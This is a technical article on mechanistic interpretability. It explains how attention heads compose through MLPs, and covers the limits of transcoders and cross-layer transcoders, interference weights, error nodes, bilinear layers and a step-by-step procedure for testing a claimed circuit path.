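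$$\sum_{a,b} z_a\, z'_b\,\big(d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b\big)$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. The number in brackets comes from the weights alone, apart from the scale of layer normalisation. In models with rotary position embeddings, it also depends on the distance between the tokens. The two activations depend on the prompt.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this method accounts for both stages of induction. At "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because features for first names in the query match features for titles in the key. Their output records that the previous token was "Aunt". At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to "Sally" partly because its key contains features for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the second stage by scaling down these features only in the attention scores of the 3 to 10% of heads that carried most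 of the signal. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

Another of their examples shows how badly a graph with fixed attention can mislead. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" feed into the answer in both cases, but different heads carry them. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits and another when it does not, because "yellow" and "red" in the query interact differently with "banana" in the key. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

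A pair's fixed weight and its two activations do not determine the attention, which also depends on the scores at other positions. Suppose a pair has a weight of 0.5 and activations of 2 and 3, so it adds 3 to one position's score, and nothing else contributes to that score. That position gets 95% of the attention if the only other position has a score of 0, but 12% if the other position has a score of 5. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered because they drew attention away.

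Their method also brings back the prompt-dependent links through MLPs that transcoders were meant to avoid. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, which makes it hard to tell which heads carried an edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but errors built up across layers until they dominated the graph.

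An analyst who has already chosen a sender and a receiver does not face this explosion of routes. For K-composition through the MLP between them, one could take the query's features from an SAE and use a transcoder for the MLP. If the sender attends to position $j$ with weight $A^s$, query feature $a$ and transcoder feature $k$ contribute

$$A^s\, z_a\,\big(d_a^\top W_{QK}^r f_{dec,k}\big)\big(f_{enc,k}^\top W_{OV}^s x_j\big)$$

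to the receiver's score whenever feature $k$ is active. Both heads and the MLP then have fixed weights. The sender's own attention, the activation of the query feature and the competition between positions still have to come from a run of the model.

### Features that are never active together

The fixed weight between two features can be large even if no text ever activates both. Ameisen and colleagues call these fixed weights *virtual weights*, and call the ones that don't affect the model's behaviour *interference*. Interference arises because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors have to overlap.

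The overlap can be considerable even without training. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, but the largest similarity between an encoder vector and 24,576 random decoder vectors will be about 0.15. A ranking of connections by weight or by $P_k$ will therefore always have a top entry, whether or not the model uses that connection.

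Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in an 18-layer model. They looked at a feature that makes the model name a game, and many of its strongest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. To filter these out, they weighted each connection by how active the source $i$ is when the target $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

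Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations, and the averages run over a large sample of text. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The following made-up example shows what it does for three sources of one target:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active in the same contexts | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
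| Usually active with the target | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Switches the target off | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The weighting removes the first connection, as intended, and many more of the game feature's top connections made sense afterwards. But it also removes the third, which matters because it keeps the target inactive. The second connection has a small virtual weight but now ranks first, mainly because of the activations. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

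Unlike the virtual weight, TWERA estimates how much a connection contributes on a certain kind of text, so other text could give another ranking. In this form, it covers only connections along the residual stream at one position. For a path between two heads, the average would also have to include how strongly each head attends to the relevant token.

Another option is to study a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten prompts. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feeds into features for sums that end in 5. This is good evidence that virtual weights can describe a general algorithm, but the researchers needed prompts to find the features involved.

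Olah, Turner and Conerly write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that avoiding interference was the main reason for working with attribution graphs. A graph for a single prompt contains only active features, so it leaves out connections to inactive ones, but it describes only that prompt.

#### Interference in a trained model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that poor transcoders are not the only cause of these connections. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and wrote out all the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. On the direct path from token to output, which involves no transcoder, the largest weight for "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the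 connection only makes the predictions worse.

They then estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. A weight's magnitude was a poor predictor of whether to keep it, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. For some features, however, such as one for Chinese text, the largest weights were also the helpful ones.

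The weights of a single path can be misleading. A feature for line breaks had its largest positive weights from token positions, but position also reached it through the attention heads, and the two contributions added up to a nearly constant amount. Position therefore had little net effect on the feature, although the weights of the first path alone suggested that the feature responds to it. The residual-only path between two heads can cancel an MLP-mediated path in the same way.

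### How much a transcoder misses

Even if both heads attend as expected and the feature is active, the path matrix describes the transcoder and not the MLP. A common way to measure the difference is to put the transcoder in place of the MLP and see how much the model's loss rises. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, did this for ordinary transcoders, for SAEs on the MLP's output, and for a variant they call a *skip transcoder*:

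| Model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

An ordinary transcoder with a few dozen active features can respond to input changes in only a few dozen directions, while an MLP responds to changes in many more. A skip transcoder partly makes up for this by adding a linear function of the input, $W_{skip}\,x$, to the output of the features, without making the features less interpretable.

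For a path between two heads, the extra matrix adds one term to the formula for V-composition:

$$W_{OV}^r\,\Big(I + W_{skip} + \sum_{k \in S(x)} f_{dec,k}\,f_{enc,k}^\top\Big)\,W_{OV}^s$$

The new term has no switch, so apart from attention and layer normalisation it is the same on every prompt. This makes it the most input-invariant part of any MLP-mediated path. It is also the hardest part to interpret, because it does not consist of features. Paulo and colleagues suggest splitting it into components by SVD but leave this to future work, and they did no circuit analysis. If much of a sender's effect goes through this term, the analyst has a matrix that predicts the effect but no explanation of what the MLP does.

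Loss increases of around 1% become more serious when transcoders replace every MLP at once, because each transcoder then gets input that the earlier ones have already distorted. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with *cross-layer transcoders*. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and an average of 88 active features per token. The one used in the Dallas example, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

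The 18-layer model predicted the same next token on only 50% of prompts after the cross-layer transcoder replaced all its MLPs. Ordinary transcoders did worse. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports about 50% for full replacement.

Agreement can be much higher on easier prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the task the paper studies. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator still produced qualitatively the same pictures after transcoders replaced 32 of its MLPs. Agreement therefore needs to be measured on the kind of input for which the path is claimed.

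#### Error nodes

Attribution graphs keep errors from accumulating by correcting the transcoder's output for each MLP and token. Ameisen and colleagues compute the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's, and add it to the graph as an *error node*. With these corrections, and with attention and layer normalisation frozen, the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

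An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the MLP responds to a sender in a way that the transcoder misses, that response becomes part of the error node. The signal reaching the receiver then seems to start at the MLP, and the graph omits the sender's contribution to it. An attribution graph can therefore underestimate how much one head affects another through an MLP.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question. They found that heads attend to the right option because of features for correct answers, but error nodes obscured what input those features received from other tokens.

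Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure this. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features. The *completeness score* also counts partial explanations. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and ordinary transcoders had 0.37, but their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. Features explained most steps in both graphs, but the ordinary transcoders' graph had longer chains of features, so there were more places where errors could interrupt the trace.

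### Which MLP carried the path

Cross-layer transcoders have lower errors and shorter paths, but they are poorly suited to showing which MLP a path goes through. In GPT-2 small, for example, the MLPs of layers 3 to 6 lie between heads 3.0 and 7.9. A cross-layer feature that detects the output of 3.0 in layer 3 can write to the outputs of all four MLPs. The graph sums these contributions into a single edge, so a path through one feature may represent the work of up to four MLPs.

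A more serious problem is that the sender can drop out of the path. Between heads 4.11 and 5.5, only the layer 4 MLP can respond to 4.11. But features in layers 0 to 3 can also help reproduce that MLP's output, and they take their input before 4.11 has written anything. If they approximate the output well, the graph will attribute it to them even if the real MLP's output depended on 4.11.

Lange and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shortcut in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They hand-set the weights of a two-layer network so that it computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs within each pair, and one neuron in the second layer combines the results. They then trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the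 outputs perfectly. The ordinary transcoder for the second layer took its input from the first layer's results, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of the original inputs and wrote the second layer's output directly.

The training objective favours this solution because it penalises active features, but adds only a small penalty when a feature already active in an early layer writes to more layers. If a feature writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, the length of its combined decoder vector grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, whereas using a separate feature in each layer would incur about $N$ times the penalty of a single feature.

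Lange and colleagues also found signs of this in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. They then looked at how Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software license with "sell". With ordinary transcoders, they found features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

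The evidence from language models is less conclusive than the toy example because nobody knows the true circuit. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma might use a lookup table and that the intermediate step found by the ordinary transcoders might be an artifact. One commenter on the work argued that such differences matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. That standard is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but a claim about composition through an MLP concerns the steps of the computation, so a shortcut makes it wrong even if every output is right.

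Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary support. In two open cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Ordinary transcoders or the neurons themselves are therefore safer for tracing a path between particular heads.

### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Ordinary transcoders can also reproduce an MLP's outputs without computing them in the same way. Olah (2025) constructed a simple case in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original model takes the absolute value of each input separately, which requires two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder learned these neurons almost exactly. But when 5% of the training data was one repeated point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, the transcoder also learned a feature for that point.

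The extra feature lowers the penalty for active features, since one feature is active instead of three. But its encoder and decoder vectors link three inputs that are unrelated in the model. An analyst who computed a path through this feature would find fixed weights for an interaction that does not exist. Web text contains many repeated passages, so the same could happen in a language model.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. In the toy example, this largely removed the false feature. Olah presents the result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where many features share the same neurons.

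Experiments by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the problem extends well beyond repeated data. They trained some transcoders for a layer of Gemma 3 4B from random starting weights and others from the directions of the MLP's neurons. The second group reached the same loss faster. Encoder vectors were similar to a neuron's for 11% of features in the first group and 92% in the second. Two transcoders can therefore be equally accurate but divide the computation into very different features, so an analyst can't use low error to decide which division to believe.

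They also checked which features matter for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one MLP. In the matching transcoders, only features that closely copied these neurons had strong effects. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. A second group of less similar features wrote to the same part of the stream, but Shabalin and Piotrowski consider it an artifact of training.

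Interventions on cross-layer transcoders give more favourable results, at least over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both the original and the rebuilt model, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A path through one MLP to a nearby head is therefore much easier to trust than a path through several.

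### MLPs that need no approximation

Some of these problems disappear if the model has MLPs that one can analyse exactly. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, and showed that they fit into the mathematical framework that Elhage and colleagues had developed for attention-only models. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned the idea into practical methods. The layer computes

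$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\big[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For any output direction $r$, the result is $x^\top Q\,x$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and on $r$. If a sender adds $u$ to the stream, the MLP's output in that direction changes by exactly

$$2\,x^\top Q\,u + u^\top Q\,u$$

The second term depends only on what the sender writes, while the first also depends on the rest of the stream, in a way that the weights fully determine. For example, suppose a neuron computes $(a + c)^2$, where $a$ comes from the sender and $c$ from the context. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $2c + 1$, which is 1 if $c = 0$, 3 if $c = 1$ and −1 if $c = -1$. The effect varies with the context and can change sign, but one formula covers every case without needing a list of active features or an error term.

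$Q$ can also be split into eigenvectors, so that the output is a sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^\top x)^2$. Pearce and colleagues tested this by training a bilinear network to decide whether an image resembles a hidden target or its negative. Its weights had one large eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector computed the required similarity and was enough to do the task. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". They described the layer's inputs and outputs there with SAE features, so the interpretation relied on an approximation, although the computation itself did not.

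Accuracy seems to be a small obstacle. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched the gated layers of current models when given the same training time, and did slightly worse when given the same amount of data. The main obstacle is that the model has to be trained with bilinear layers from the start, so the method can't analyse the composition between heads in GPT-2 or Llama. It also doesn't explain attention patterns, and exact weights can still connect inputs that never occur together.

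### Checking a claimed path

For existing models, these limits suggest a procedure that uses the weights to make predictions. Suppose an analyst claims that a sender affects a receiver through feature $k$ of the MLP between them.

1. **Predict from the weights.** Use $P_k$ and de-embeddings to write down which tokens the sender should attend to, when the feature should be active, and whether the receiver's score should rise or fall. Compare $P_k$ with its values for other features and other pairs of heads, since some will be large by chance. The prediction should come before looking at the feature's top examples, as in the blind case studies by Dunefsky and colleagues. A second transcoder should have a similar path.

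2. **Test on unseen prompts.** Include prompts that should activate the path and similar ones that should not, as Lange and colleagues did with their lists of verbs. Count how often the heads attend as predicted and how often the feature is active. Then patch the sender and check whether the feature's activation changes by the predicted amount.

3. **Intervene in the original model.** The usual test is to change the feature's activation and add the difference, times its decoder vector, to the output of the real MLP. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide an open-source library for this, *circuit-tracer*, which works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. If the answer changes as predicted, the model uses that direction later on. But the test doesn't show that the MLP writes it in response to the sender. And because the receiver's input is a sum, adding the decoder vector shifts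 its score by the fixed weight whether or not the claim is true.

Testing the MLP itself requires changing its input. One can patch the sender while holding the MLP's input along the feature's encoder vector at its original value, then run the real MLP on that input. If the claim is right, most of the predicted change along the decoder vector should disappear. Random directions and the encoder vectors of other features serve as controls.

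4. **Report the share left in the error term.** When the sender changes, the MLP's output changes by

$$\Delta m = \sum_k \Delta z_k\, f_{dec,k} + \Delta\varepsilon$$

   where $\Delta z_k$ is the change in each feature's activation and $\Delta\varepsilon$ is the part that the transcoder misses. Multiply each term by the direction that determines the receiver's score. If the MLP's response lowers the score by 2.0, for example, feature $k$ might account for 0.9, the other features for 0.5 and the error for 0.6. The claimed path then explains 45% of the MLP-mediated effect, and 30% has no explanation.

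Two details can invalidate the third step. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their interventions, which is fine for V-composition but hides any effect of a query or key on attention. For Q- or K-composition, the analyst should let attention respond, or at least measure the score before the softmax. They also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which is useful for exploring, but a test of a particular path should choose the layer in advance.

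The fourth step needs a patched run. An attribution graph cannot replace it, because the graph holds the error constant. The step is necessary even when the average error is low, because the sender may change only a small part of the MLP's output, and a transcoder that reproduces the rest almost perfectly can still miss that part.
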